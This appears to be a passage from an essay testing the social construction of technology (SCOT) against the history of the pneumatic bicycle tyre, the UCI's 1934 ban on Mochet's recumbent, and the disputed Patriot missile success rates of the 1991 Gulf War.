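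Du Cros also reported that, despite their wins, air-tyred safeties were banned by a meeting in London later that summer. Cycling's governing body similarly banned another fast machine, the recumbent, in 1934. The resistance to the tyre was brief. In 1890 a team of Irish riders took it to England, where R. J. Mecredy won all four national safety championships, at 1, 5, 25 and 50 miles. High-wheelers had separate championships that year, and F. J. Osmond won all of those on solid tyres.

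### Closure by redefinition

Pinch and Bijker argue that the races ended the dispute for the sporting cyclists and the general public. Both groups accepted the air tyre because its meaning had been "translated" into a solution to the problem of how to go as fast as possible. Neither group had become convinced that it was a good way to reduce vibration.

They add that this outcome was not logically necessary. Someone could have objected that speed is not a bicycle's most important quality, or that a track race does not measure its speed on ordinary roads. They compare this with motor racing, where a Formula One car's performance has little bearing on what a buyer needs from a family saloon. Racing was one of several forms of test, and they agree with the historian Edward Constant that historians of technology should pay more attention to how people test machines.

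The argument explains well why speed counted. Racing cyclists already wanted speed, and they would hardly have adopted a heavier, puncture-prone tyre just for comfort. But if Hume had finished last at Belfast and Liverpool, the same standard would have given racers a good reason to reject the tyre. Redefinition selected which kind of performance mattered, but the tyre's success still depended on how well it performed. As with the high-wheeler, this fits the weak reading of SCOT.

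The London ban affected whether the air tyre's performance counted, but it didn't change how fast the tyre was. According to du Cros, the officials who excluded it were reacting to its speed. A supporter of the strong reading could point out that officials decide which machines may race, and that nobody can demonstrate the speed of a tyre that is banned from racing. This is true, and it matters for what people come to believe.

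Racers' earlier beliefs also make it difficult to explain the tyre's acceptance as redefinition. An 1891 editorial in the magazine *Cycling*, quoted by Ritchie, recalled that the experts had shaken their heads when the big tyres appeared. Some accepted that the tyres might be useful on roads or rough grass, but none imagined that they would win on the world's fastest tracks. These sceptics were already judging the tyre as a racing tyre and expected it to be slow. They later changed their minds about its performance but kept the same standard, so this was ordinary learning rather than redefinition.

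Touring cyclists still cared about vibration, the problem Dunlop had set out to solve. In his 1890 handbook, Mecredy ranked comfort first among the tyre's advantages, with speed as a further benefit. He wrote that few people understood how wearying vibration was, and that air tyres almost doubled an average tourist's powers on bad roads. The races may have convinced these riders that the tyre was sound, but their reason to buy it was still relief from vibration. Closure by redefinition therefore describes the racing cyclists better than it describes the public.

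Mecredy also estimated that the tyre added half a mile an hour on the Great North Road, which had one of the best surfaces in Britain, and up to three miles an hour on rough roads. For a cyclist travelling at 15 miles an hour, that is a gain of 3 to 20 percent. The pattern fits the physics, but the size of the estimates deserves more caution because Mecredy sat on the board of Dunlop's company.

Pinch and Bijker found no close equivalent of this kind of closure in their study of solar physics. They suggested that it may work better in technology, where more groups are involved. That seems plausible, since a design that disappoints one group is then more likely to solve a problem for another. But the air tyre is a less clear-cut example than they needed, because the two problems had the same physical cause.

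### How the engineers came round

After explaining how cyclists and the public accepted the tyre, Pinch and Bijker remark that the engineers' acceptance is another story, which "need not be told here". The omission is awkward because engineers were the group most likely to judge the tyre by how it was made, so they are the hardest test for an account that relies on a change in the tyre's meaning. Much of the missing story can be reconstructed from what makers exhibited and patented.

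Their doubts were reasonable. Robert Scott, the American manufacturer whose design had nearly matched the Rover, published a book on cycling in 1889. The Public Domain Review reports that he admired the air tyre as a cure for vibration but worried about its "cutting and collapsing". Dunlop's first tyre was also hard to mend. Rubenson explains in *Patents, Profits, & Perceptions* that Dunlop had glued the casing around the outside of the metal rim, which made the fragile air tube hard to reach. The earliest valves let air in but not out.

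Inventors dealt with these faults quickly. In September 1890 Charles Welch patented a tyre with a hoop of wire in each edge, which held the tyre on the rim when it was inflated but let a rider take it off. Five weeks later William Bartlett patented a different detachable tyre, which was the first to reach the market, according to the Online Bicycle Museum. In 1891 Charles Woods produced a valve that worked in both directions, and the Michelin brothers in France introduced a tyre that riders could remove and repair without a mechanic. Dunlop's company, which had lost the protection of its original patent, bought Welch's.

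Stanley Show figures from Harry Hewitt Griffin, quoted by Ritchie, indicate that makers switched to air tyres in stages. Every tyre at the 1889 show was solid, and in 1890 there were 20 air-tyred bicycles. At the first show of 1891, 54 percent of the tyres were cushion tyres, which were hollow but not inflated, and 14 percent were air tyres. By that autumn, air tyres had risen to roughly 39 percent and cushion tyres had fallen to about 32 percent. In 1893, 85 percent were air tyres and 8 percent were cushion tyres.

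The cushion tyre gave some of the air tyre's softness without the risk of a puncture. Makers preferred it for a time even though air tyres had already won the championships of 1890, so racing success alone had not persuaded them. Air tyres overtook cushion tyres in the year after Welch and Bartlett filed their patents. The timing suggests that makers switched because air tyres had become easier to repair, although they may also have needed that year to obtain enough of them.

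A lecture at the 1891 Stanley Show, reported by Griffin in *Cycling*, gives a more direct view of technical opinion. In it, E. R. Shipton, the secretary of the Cyclists' Touring Club, discussed what a tyre had to do. By then only inflated tyres seemed worth serious consideration. For general use, a tyre had to be simple, cheap, easy to repair and inflate, nearly airtight, quick to deflate, resistant to cuts and available in quantity. Speed was not on this list but came up separately, in a discussion of how to make a racing tyre lighter with a thinner inner tube and silk instead of heavy canvas.

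So the engineers seem to have changed their minds mainly because other inventors fixed the faults they had complained about. This case fits the everyday account of how a machine comes to work, which SCOT was meant to replace. Racing still contributed indirectly, because Hume's and Mecredy's victories created a demand for air tyres, which gave companies a reason to pay for valves and detachable edges.

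### A fast tyre that failed practical riders

American cyclists adopted a different air tyre, the single-tube, which shows what could happen when racing set the standard for everyone. It combined the casing and the air tube in one piece, like a length of hose, and the maker usually glued it to a wooden rim. Rubenson traces its success to Albert Pope, who introduced it on his bicycles in 1891 because it was the only type he could use without paying for someone else's patent. It also cost half as much as other tyres. By the late 1890s, after makers had thinned its walls, American cyclists regarded a small, hard single-tube as the fastest tyre for the road.

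The single-tube tyre was hard to repair. The rider could not reach the inner layer and could only plug small holes with rubber. If the fabric tore, a workshop had to strip off the outer rubber and rebuild it. Recreational riders had tolerated the expense during the cycling boom of the 1890s, but people who wanted a bicycle for daily transport found it harder to bear. Foreign importers refused the tyre, and one Danish buyer said that "our people won't take single tube tires".

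Rubenson blames the tyre in large part for the collapse of American cycling, which began in 1898. He argues that cars cannot have caused the decline, because it started more than twenty years before they were common. That is a lot to blame on a tyre, especially since its low price also made new bicycles cheaper. But his account supports Pinch and Bijker's remark that racing is only one possible test, since the tyre was fast but inconvenient. Americans continued to use it for about forty years, partly because tyre manufacturers had a near-monopoly and no reason to offer anything else.

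### The dispute over the history

Cycling historians have attacked the factual basis of the SCOT account. Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie, in *Cycle History 10*, report that Nick Clayton opened a 1999 conference in the Netherlands with a paper on the "many serious historical inaccuracies" in Bijker's work on the bicycle. Clayton, who edited *The Boneshaker*, the journal of a club for veteran cycles, called his paper "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum". The argument continued in *Technology and Culture* in 2002, where Clayton published "SCOT: Does It Answer?", Bijker and Pinch replied, and Bruce Epperson, who had studied Pope's company, added a comment.

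Errors of fact damage SCOT only where its argument relies on them, so each one needs checking against the step it supports. Ritchie's thesis allows this check for the air tyre because it draws heavily on the cycling press of the time. Ritchie is not neutral, since he co-edited the volume containing Clayton's paper and thanked Clayton for reading his text. But he is not hostile to SCOT either, as he uses its idea of relevant social groups and redraws one of Bijker's diagrams to fit the cycling world.

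Pinch and Bijker (1984) write that handicappers soon had to give racers on high-wheelers a considerable start against air-tyred low-wheelers. W. J. Grew's *The Cycle Industry* (1921), which Ritchie quotes, has a nearly identical sentence, but it refers to racers on solid tyres rather than on high-wheelers. Grew's version compares one tyre with another, whereas the 1984 version compares machines that also differed in their wheels and gearing.

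The 1984 wording is also misleading about the sporting cyclists. Pinch and Bijker describe them as high-wheel riders who had no vibration problem, yet Arthur du Cros was already racing a solid-tyred safety when he beat Hume. Some racers therefore had small wheels, and the vibration problem that came with them, before they had air tyres. The claim that the air tyre outpaced all its rivals on its first appearance is true of the Belfast meeting, but a rider on solid tyres beat it two weeks later.

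The main sequence still holds after these corrections. People mocked the tyre, racing changed many minds, and racers adopted it for speed. Grew wrote that within a year of serious manufacture no ambitious racer would compete on anything else. But the corrections make redefinition a smaller part of the explanation, since some of the racers had reason to want a softer ride from the start.

Ritchie also complains that Bijker undervalues sport in explaining the design of bicycles. In his view, the high-wheeler makes sense only as a sporting machine, and no bicycle design has ever been final, because new groups keep changing it. The complaint about sport hardly applies to the 1984 account of the air tyre, in which racing is decisive. If anything, that account overstates racing's influence on people who did not race.

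### Whether the tyre made the safety bicycle work

Most buyers had chosen the safety bicycle while it still had solid tyres. Before anyone raced on Dunlop's air tyre, safeties were already selling well in the United States and had taken most of the British market. Rubenson nevertheless writes that air tyres made safeties popular in the United States and forced Pope to change course.

The safety was also already faster on the road, even without air tyres. The Rover had set its 100-mile record on solid tyres in 1885, and George Mills's long-distance rides in 1886 allow a closer comparison because the same man rode both types of machine. In August he covered 268 miles in 24 hours on a high-wheeler, and in October 295 miles on a solid-tyred safety, about 10 percent more. Weather and pacing could account for some of the difference.

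On the track, by contrast, the safety was catching up with the high-wheeler even without air tyres. Ritchie gives the competition records recognised by the National Cyclists' Union, which governed the sport in England. In 1889, before air tyres had reached the championships, the mile record was 2 minutes 31.8 seconds on a high-wheeler and 2 minutes 37 seconds on a safety. The safety's mile record had been almost 19 seconds slower in 1885. Over five miles, the safety was less than four seconds behind the high-wheeler in 1889. According to Ritchie, the safety proved faster in 1890, when Mecredy won his championships on air tyres.

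For track racers, then, the tyre seems to have been the last improvement the safety needed. By 1893 riders on air-tyred safeties held every world track record from a quarter of a mile to 24 hours, but James Blair, an official of the Union, also credited their speed to the better surface at the Herne Hill track in London and the use of tandems as pacemakers.

Makers also tried the air tyre on the high-wheeler. Pinch and Bijker mention one example, the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, with its 56-inch wheel. The tyre did not keep the older machine in use, so it cannot have made the difference alone. It helped less on a large wheel, which already rolled easily over stones, and the rider still sat just as high and was just as likely to pitch over the front. The Union abandoned its high-wheel championships in 1893.

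## The recumbent bicycle, faster but banned in 1934

In 1934 the world governing body of cycling, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), banned the recumbent, a fast bicycle on which the rider leans back in a low seat and pedals with the legs stretched out in front. The ban lasted, whereas the officials who kept air-tyred bicycles out of a London race meeting in 1889 had barely delayed them. The recumbent's history is a harder test for SCOT than the Rover's, because one group had the authority to overrule the others.

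### Mochet's machine

Recumbents had existed for about forty years by then. Hadland and Lessing, in *A Complete Illustrated History of the Recumbent Bicycle*, describe a geared one that Charles Challand, a professor in Geneva, built in the 1890s, and the J-Rad, which a Stuttgart firm began making in 1921. The designers of these early machines seem to have wanted comfort above all, but Charles Mochet, a French builder of light cars, wanted speed. He had made a four-wheeled pedal car for his son, which led to a range of adult models called Vélocars. They handled badly on banked cycling tracks, so in 1932 he brought out essentially half a Vélocar, with two wheels in line. This "Vélo-Vélocar" had 50 cm wheels set 146 cm apart, and its pedal axle was about 12 cm higher than the seat.

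A cyclist needs a power of ½ρC<sub>d</sub>Av³ to push through still air, where ρ is the air's density, C<sub>d</sub> is the drag coefficient, which depends on the shape of rider and machine, A is their frontal area, and v is their speed. Lying back reduces A. According to the University of Houston's *Bike Variations*, about 85 percent of a cyclist's effort at 25 mph (40 km/h) goes into overcoming air resistance. If the power for everything else rises in proportion to speed, a rider at that speed who reduces C<sub>d</sub>A by a fifth can go about 7 percent faster with the same effort. On a steep climb the advantage nearly disappears, because the rider is moving slowly and most of the work goes into lifting weight.

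Arnfried Schmitz recounts the races in an article reprinted in *THIS is the primary reason many of you have never tried* (2024). Mochet first approached Henri Lemoine, a professional, who was astonished at how comfortable the machine was and how easily it steered but refused to race on it, perhaps because other cyclists made fun of it. Francis Faure, a lesser rider, agreed to race on it. At the start of his first race, the other riders asked whether he was tired and wanted a nap, but they stopped laughing when he left them behind. He went on to beat the leading track riders of Europe.

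### The hour record and the ruling

The most prestigious record in cycling was the distance ridden in one hour. In October 1932, before the attempt, Mochet asked the UCI whether his machine was legal. The UCI had banned fairings, or streamlined covers, in 1914, but it replied that the Vélo-Vélocar had no such additions and that there was no reason to forbid it. On 7 July 1933 Faure rode 45.055 km on a Paris track, 1.8 percent farther than the 44.247 km Oscar Egg had set almost twenty years earlier. On 29 August Maurice Richard also beat Egg's distance, riding 44.777 km on an upright bicycle.

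Faure beat Richard's distance by only 278 metres, but that margin probably understates how much the recumbent helped, since Faure had never ridden at Richard's level on an upright. A fairing made a bigger difference. In late 1933 Marcel Berthet, aged 47 by Schmitz's account, covered 49.992 km in an hour on a streamlined upright bicycle. In March 1939 Faure became the first to pass 50 km, on a streamlined recumbent, but he went only about 1 percent farther than Berthet.

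The UCI's congress considered both hour records on 3 February 1934. An amateur rode a Vélo-Vélocar around the conference table. The English delegate, surprised at how safe it was, thought it might be the bicycle of the future, while an Italian delegate, Bertholini, said it was not a bicycle. Some officials felt that a second-class cyclist should not hold the hour record. Paul Rousseau, the French commissioner, replied that the UCI existed to regulate races and prohibit aerodynamic aids, not to define the bicycle. The congress recognised Richard's record and adopted a new definition, which took effect on 1 April.

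Under that definition, the pedal axle had to be 24 to 30 cm above the ground and 58 to 75 cm from the front axle. The nose of the saddle could be no more than 12 cm behind the pedal axle. Cycling Weekly's *Bending the (UCI) rules* also gives 12 cm, but Hadland and Lessing give 10 cm. Either limit excluded a rider who sat far behind the pedals. The UCI moved Faure's record to a new category for human-powered vehicles.

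Schmitz reports that the definition passed by 58 votes to 46. Parker (2013), in *Hitler Elected President and Other Bad News from 1934*, written for the recumbent maker Cruzbike, gives the same count but describes a single vote to cancel Faure's record and impose the new standards. Schmitz was not writing for a manufacturer, but according to Human Power's *In this issue*, he worked from conversations with one of the people involved, Mochet's son Georges. Hadland and Lessing describe the ruling without giving a count. The figure is plausible, but it seems to come from the losing side. If it is right, 44 percent of the votes went against the definition.

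Nobody at the congress seems to have called the machine slow. Those who complained about Faure assumed it was fast, since they thought a second-class rider could hold the record only with its help. Jean Wauthier, a later technical adviser to the UCI, explained the federation's thinking in BikeRadar's *Jean Wauthier, UCI technical advisor*. He said racing should glorify the rider's abilities "to the exclusion of all other factors". Someone who holds that standard can reject a bicycle because it is fast. Mochet's supporters and opponents could therefore agree about its performance and still reach opposite verdicts, as admirers and critics of the high-wheeler had done.

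The UCI could decide what counted as a racing bicycle, much as the parties to a contract can name who will judge whether someone has met its terms. But it could not change the speed of Mochet's machine, and Faure kept beating Richard in exhibition races across Europe. The ruling is also hard to describe as closure, even closure by redefinition. The UCI redefined the word "bicycle" but not the problem the machine solved, and Mochet, who appealed without success and died that June, never accepted the result.

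### Two faster machines

In a 2015 research note, Ahmed, Qureshi and Khan contrast the rejection of the recumbent with the adoption of the safety bicycle. In a passage quoted in the forum post *The Social Construct of the Recumbent*, they describe their method as combining SCOT with "Bijker's two power theory". The comparison is good because the Rover, a safety bicycle, first broke a record by less than 2 percent, as Mochet's machine did, yet safety bicycles soon took most of the British market.

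The two kinds of power come from Bijker's 1995 book. Semiotic power lies in meanings that people take for granted, so that some choices seem natural and others hardly occur to them. The micropolitics of power is the everyday dealings through which people get others to act as they want. Artefacts are part of both kinds of power. A passage of the book, quoted in the bicycle research blog entry *139* (2013), describes them as "constituting power strategies and solidifying power relations".

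In 1885 no single layout had much semiotic power, and the Rover was one odd machine among many. By 1934 nearly everyone knew what a bicycle looked like, and Bertholini could dismiss Mochet's machine by saying it wasn't a bicycle. The micropolitics had changed too. The Rover's makers could stage their own race and advertise the result, but Mochet needed the hour record, which counted only if the UCI recognised it.

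Fixed ideas about bicycles can't be the whole explanation, though, because the upright was just as familiar in October 1932, when the UCI approved the Vélo-Vélocar. Faure started winning between then and the ban. His wins suggest that the interests he threatened played a part, but the evidence for this is thin. Schmitz reports only rumours that professional riders and manufacturers of uprights lobbied for the ban. The Online Bicycle Museum's *1934-1936 Mochet Velo-Velocar* adds that the UCI would not have dared to ban a machine made by a large firm such as Peugeot, which could have gone to court. This may be true, but the museum offers no evidence.

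### Unequal and missing groups

The 1984 paper had no concept for the UCI's advantage, and this became the main sociological criticism of it. Stewart Russell published a response in 1986, and Klein and Kleinman cite him for the point that a supposed group may really be a diverse collection of subgroups for whom somebody claims to speak. They credit Langdon Winner (1993) with observing that SCOT takes an essentially pluralist view of society, in which outcomes emerge from bargaining among many groups. They linked this view to the two faults they found in SCOT, that it treats groups as equals and can miss those kept out of the design process.

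They proposed studying social structures, which they defined as "rules of play" that give some actors more resources and capacities than others. The UCI case fits this well, because its delegates could vote on the definition of a bicycle, decide which records stood and change the rules after a machine had won under the old ones, while Mochet could only write letters. Russell's point also applies. The delegates spoke for cycling, but cyclists included both racers who wanted a fair contest and tourists who wanted an easier ride, and the congress argued almost entirely about racing.

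Rousseau and the English delegate both spoke against excluding Mochet's machine, so the recumbent is better evidence of unequal power than of groups with no voice. Disabled cyclists are a clearer example of a missing group, because Pinch and Bijker counted even opponents of cycling among their groups but not disabled riders. Norcliffe (2022), in *Disability and cycling technology*, describes how disabled people, with their families and technicians, helped to develop and adapt cycles. He identifies seven types that they used, including hand-driven machines, tandems and machines built for stability, all with examples from the nineteenth century or earlier.

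According to the summary in STS Infrastructures' *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, Pinch and Bijker replied that they had no serious quarrel with Russell's general approach, since he too wanted to explain how society shapes technology. On his complaint about social structure, they answered that relevant groups include people who reject an artefact or suffer from it, as well as those who use and support it. This answers the charge of omission in principle, because nothing in SCOT prevents a researcher from including disabled cyclists. But it leaves the charge of inequality unanswered, because a complete list of the groups interested in Mochet's bicycle would not show that one of them controlled the record book.

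Bijker gave a more general defence in 1995. He asked readers to treat his framework as "a collection of sensitizing concepts" that guides research, rather than as a program to follow mechanically. Klein and Kleinman agreed that this was sensible, but pointed out that the same advice applies to any set of concepts, so it gives no reason to prefer his. They also thought that his treatment of power was too vague and came too late in the book. The defence is a fair answer to anyone who expects a method to find every group automatically. But if the concepts are meant to direct attention, critics can reasonably object to where they direct it. Bijker added two concepts of power, which suggests that he saw the gap himself.

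### Whether the machine was good enough

The ban did not apply to people who rode for pleasure or transport. The journalist A. C. Davison made this point in the magazine *Cycling* in April 1934, writing that if the recumbent proved faster, "the public, who are the final arbiters", would call it a bicycle whatever the legislators thought (quoted in Hadland and Lessing). On the figures above, a fifth less drag would still make a cyclist about 6 percent faster at 20 km/h on a level road, so touring riders had something to gain.

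Heine, in *Riding the First Recumbent*, reports that recumbents were popular among French touring cyclists in the mid-1930s, after the ban, and that several companies sold them. Organisers admitted them to Paris–Brest–Paris, a long-distance ride, and gave them their own category in technical trials because they were too heavy to compete with uprights. Riders then lost interest, and by the late 1930s recumbents appeared in almost half of the "for sale" advertisements in magazines such as *Le Cycliste*. Heine concludes that recumbents became unpopular because they did not work well enough, not because of the ban.

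Heine's evidence from riding a recumbent is weaker than his evidence from the advertisements. He tried a surviving Mochet that was too small for him, had to splay his knees around the handlebars, and kept falling over. He blamed the universal joint in the steering, which made him think about every turn. The owner, who had practised, rode it impressively well but found the seat not very comfortable and was reluctant to take the bicycle into the hills. Lemoine had praised both the comfort and the steering in the 1930s. Heine is also a specialist in upright touring bicycles. Even so, a bicycle that takes practice is at a disadvantage with buyers who can already ride another kind.

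The record on hills is mixed. Hadland and Lessing describe how Henri Martin, one of Mochet's workers, outperformed many upright riders in a 1934 mountain trial on a touring model that weighed nearly 45 pounds (20 kg). *velo velocars*, a page on a site about Mochet's machines, lists several ordinary road races that Manuel Morand entered on a recumbent in 1934, after the ban. He kept up respectable speeds for part of the way, but the main bunch outworked him towards the finish. Riders in a bunch take turns sheltering one another from the wind, which reduces the same air resistance that a recumbent does, so a solo hour on a track suited Mochet's design best.

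Sales were low even by the standards of earlier recumbents. Mochet's firm made about 400 Vélo-Vélocars between 1932 and 1940. Hadland and Lessing put production of the J-Rad at about 2,000, although it had no racing success to advertise. The J-Rad disappeared in 1923 without being banned, after its quality declined and a rider died in an accident. Cycling Weekly reverses the usual explanation, claiming that the UCI acted mainly because the public had shown little interest in buying recumbents and the federation did not want such machines to win its biggest races. But Mochet's recumbent had been on sale for little more than a year by then, which is a short time in which to judge demand.

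The ban explains why recumbents vanished from official racing, but Heine's account better explains why touring riders gave them up. The two explanations are connected, because with more customers and better-known riders, Mochet and his rivals might have corrected the faults sooner. Parker argues that the ruling crippled a young industry and fixed the public's idea of what a bicycle should look like. Wauthier called competitive cycling a valuable "shop window" for manufacturers, and Mochet had lost his place in it. Over several years, his firm did simplify the steering, move an awkward gear lever and strengthen a seat support that tended to break. According to *velo velocars*, the firm's last recumbent, which appeared in about 1941, was the easiest to ride.

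## The Patriot missile and the dispute over its hits in 1991

The performance of the Patriot missile in the Gulf War of 1991 is much harder to establish than the speed of Mochet's recumbent. Faure had ridden the recumbent for an hour on a track, so nobody at the cycling congress of 1934 seems to have doubted that it was fast. The US Army used Patriots to defend Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud missiles, and estimates of the share of Scuds they destroyed range from about 100 percent to about zero. Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, the co-founder of SCOT, discuss the dispute in their book on technology, *The Golem at Large*. A warhead either explodes or doesn't, so the case is a good test of the strong reading of SCOT, according to which there is no fact beyond the groups' verdict.

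### How a Patriot was meant to stop a Scud

The Patriot began as an anti-aircraft missile, and the Army modified it in the late 1980s to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by members of a panel that the American Physical Society had appointed to examine the dispute, describes how it worked. A ground radar tracks the Patriot and its target, and a computer steers the Patriot up the path the target is falling along. A small radar in the Patriot should then detect the target and set off the warhead just in front of it. The explosion throws out about 900 pellets of 50 grams each, which can destroy a target within roughly 5 to 10 metres.

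The Patriot's explosion has to be timed very exactly. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) gives the speed of the Patriot's fragments as no more than 2.5 km a second, and the speed at which the Patriot and the Scud approach each other as 3.0 to 3.5 km a second. If the Patriot explodes after the Scud's warhead has passed, the warhead outruns the fragments.

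Iraq's Scuds were difficult targets partly because they were badly made. Iraqi engineers had doubled the range to about 600 km by lengthening the fuel tanks and cutting the warhead from about 1,000 kg to 300 kg. The modified missiles came down faster than those the Patriot was designed to stop. They usually broke apart on the way down, so the warhead arrived ahead of a stream of debris, and some fell in a spiral.

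### The falling official score

The official figures fell for more than a year after the war. Those in the table come from Collins and Pinch and from Sullivan and colleagues.

| Date | Who made the claim | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 1991 | General Norman Schwarzkopf | 33 of 33 "destroyed" |
| 15 February 1991 | President George Bush | 41 of 42 "intercepted" |
| 13 March 1991 | US Army | 45 of 47 intercepted (96 percent) |
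| 25 April 1991 | Raytheon, the manufacturer | 90 percent destroyed over Saudi Arabia, 50 percent over Israel |
| May 1991 | US Army | 80 percent success in Saudi Arabia, 50 percent in Israel (69 percent overall) |
| April 1992 | US Army | 70 percent success in Saudi Arabia, 40 percent in Israel (59 percent overall) |

The verdict on the Patriot changed after the war ended in February 1991 because people examined the evidence more carefully, and perhaps also because "intercepted" and "destroyed" are different standards. The last figure covers about 44 engagements, each consisting of all the Patriots fired at one Scud. The Army counted 22 warhead kills, 18 failures and 4 "mission kills", in which the warhead survived but did less harm than it otherwise would have. It credited the Patriot with deflecting two of these four Scuds and weakening the explosion of the other two.

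The evidence behind these scores was poor. Patriot units did not routinely carry data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that they would cause malfunctions. In Saudi Arabia a single engineer investigated about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. The Army then treated a lack of reported damage as evidence of success. The Patriot's own displays were unreliable too. Its chief engineer told investigators that the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance, where there was little or no chance of one.

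Those investigators came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence of a kill in about 9 percent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. It found weaker evidence for another 16 percent, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. Sullivan and colleagues calculate that these shares represent about 4 and 7 of the 44 Scuds. Collins and Pinch warn that the low figures estimate only the kills we can be confident about, and that the Patriot may have destroyed more.

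Israel had better ground data because its forces inspected the impact sites quickly after each attack. Moshe Arens, a former defence minister, and Dan Shomron, the wartime chief of staff, later said the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The US Army's figure of 40 percent would mean about six interceptions.

### The television videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the public debate by comparing the damage in Israel before and after the Patriots arrived. The damage was greater afterwards, though not by a statistically significant amount, and Postol argued that this was incompatible with a 96 percent success rate. He and his colleague George Lewis then studied television news footage of the engagements, which the Army had not used in its scoring.

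A news camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud at high altitude falls about 70 metres, or one frame-length, between frames. A Patriot's fireball stays almost still, so it marks the place of the explosion, but the explosion can happen at any moment between two frames. If the fireball first appears N frame-lengths behind the Scud, the Scud was at least N − 1 frame-lengths past it when the Patriot exploded, because the Scud moved at most one frame-length between the explosion and the picture. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if N was about three or more, which puts the explosion at least 140 metres from the Scud. For one Patriot fired over Riyadh on 26 January, N was nine, and they estimated a miss of about 630 metres.

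This method can show that a Patriot missed by a wide margin, but it cannot prove that one destroyed a warhead. Where the fireball covered the Scud, Lewis and Postol had to judge by what happened next. Over Riyadh on 25 January, a Scud came out of the fireball much brighter than before and seemed to break up about 0.2 seconds later, so they concluded that the Patriot had hit it. But 4.23 seconds after the explosion, three cameras recorded a flash from the ground, at about the time and in about the direction expected if the warhead had survived.

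Lewis and Postol assessed 29 engagements using tapes they obtained later. They found 28 failures and no warhead kills, and left one engagement undecided because the Scud may have fallen outside the defended area. Sullivan and colleagues point out that these results contradict the Army's count even on cautious assumptions, because extensive damage or a ground flash supports 19 of the failures, and the Army's count allows for only 18 in the whole war.

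The Army and Raytheon replied that news videos could not show whether a Patriot had succeeded. GAO (1992) reported similar doubts from outside experts but, according to Sullivan and colleagues, never analysed the footage itself. Critics of the video evidence were right that the frame rate is too slow to measure a miss of a few metres, but this does not matter for misses of over a hundred metres. They also pointed out that the Army had fired about three Patriots at each Scud, so even a perfect defence would have produced many misses. Counting individual Patriots could therefore mislead, but Lewis and Postol had also scored whole engagements.

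The Raytheon engineers Stein and Kantelis and the physicist Peter Zimmerman made a more serious case in *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War"* (1999). They accepted eight of the failures because of heavy damage on the ground. They argued that Lewis and Postol's other criteria made a verdict of failure almost inevitable, since a Scud with a disabled warhead could continue on the same path and cause a flash when it hit the ground. They added that two missiles can meet at an angle, so a kill might occasionally look like a clear miss. They reported that in two such cases, recovered debris had fragment holes or parts of a Patriot in it.

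The flashes could have come from impact alone, but the energies involved make this less likely. By Sullivan and colleagues' figures, a detached warhead hits the ground with about 74 megajoules of kinetic energy, while its explosive releases about 1,100. A complete Scud would hit with much more energy, but no video shows one reaching the ground intact. Stein and colleagues answered that much smaller projectiles also produce bright flashes in tests. More direct evidence comes from one warhead that the Army recovered unexploded. A camera had followed it all or nearly all the way down without recording a flash. Six of the 18 recorded flashes coincided with extensive damage. A single unexploded warhead is weak evidence, but it suggests that most of the flashes were explosions.

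The recovered debris is harder to dismiss. Holes in a piece of a Scud show that a Patriot hit it, though the Scud of 25 January suggests that a hit could leave the warhead live. How much the holes prove depends largely on which pieces had them, and the Army's scores for individual Scuds were still classified. Even so, the eight failures that Raytheon's engineers accepted rule out the 96 percent claim, which allowed only two failures, but do not rule out 59 percent.

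The panel members did not analyse the tapes themselves, and one of the six had reservations about whether the bright object in the footage was really the warhead. The panel still judged it extremely unlikely that a new analysis would overturn the finding that Patriot had performed very poorly. Lewis and Postol defended their result again in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (2000). They have the better case on the public evidence, although "very few kills" is easier to support than "none".

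Analysts still judge interceptors from bystanders' videos, and sometimes conclude that they worked. In Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*, an analyst used footage from a suburb of Amman to study Israel's defence against an Iranian missile attack and agreed with two other researchers that the defence succeeded.

### What counted as success

Collins and Pinch use the term "evidential context" for the way one test result can seem good or bad depending on the question people ask of it. In the Riyadh engagement of 26 January, for example, one Patriot missed by hundreds of metres, a second exploded without visible effect, and the warhead blew up in an area that a television reporter called a "wasteland". Nobody was reported hurt, so the engagement went well in terms of casualties, even though the Patriot failed to destroy the warhead. According to Lewis and Postol, the Army apparently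 counted it as a success.

Deflection is an equally difficult standard to apply, because pushing a warhead away from an airfield protects the airfield, but pushing one off course over a city may send it into another street. Casualties are also hard to use as a measure of the Patriot's success. Iraq's Scuds did little damage apart from one that hit an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 people, and Collins and Pinch leave open whether the Patriot helped limit the damage elsewhere.

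The American government may have judged the Patriot mainly by its political effect. Several Arab states had joined the coalition against Iraq, and they might have left if Israel had entered the war. Iraq fired Scuds at Israel to provoke it, but Israel did not attack. An Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, quotes Schwarzkopf as saying the "Patriot's success has ensured [U.N.] coalition solidarity".

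By this standard, the Patriot could succeed without hitting anything. If Israelis believed that it protected them, their government would have come under less pressure to retaliate. Their acceptance of the Patriot would then have helped to make it work, much as the strong reading claims. But whether this belief kept Israel out of the war is a causal question, and Collins and Pinch say only that the Patriot may have played an important part. During the war, Israeli officials argued intensely with the Americans about the missile's performance, so their restraint can hardly have depended on their own confidence in its hit rate, though the public's confidence may have mattered more.

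### When a test resembles use

A test shows what one machine did in one setting. To infer from this how it would perform elsewhere, people have to accept that the two settings are alike in the respects that matter, which the test alone cannot establish. Pinch, Malcolm Ashmore and Michael Mulkay develop this point in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). One of their examples comes from Donald MacKenzie's work on nuclear missiles. The military tested the missiles by firing them at a target in the Pacific. Supporters took the results as a guide to accuracy in a nuclear war, while critics said a real war would be too different.

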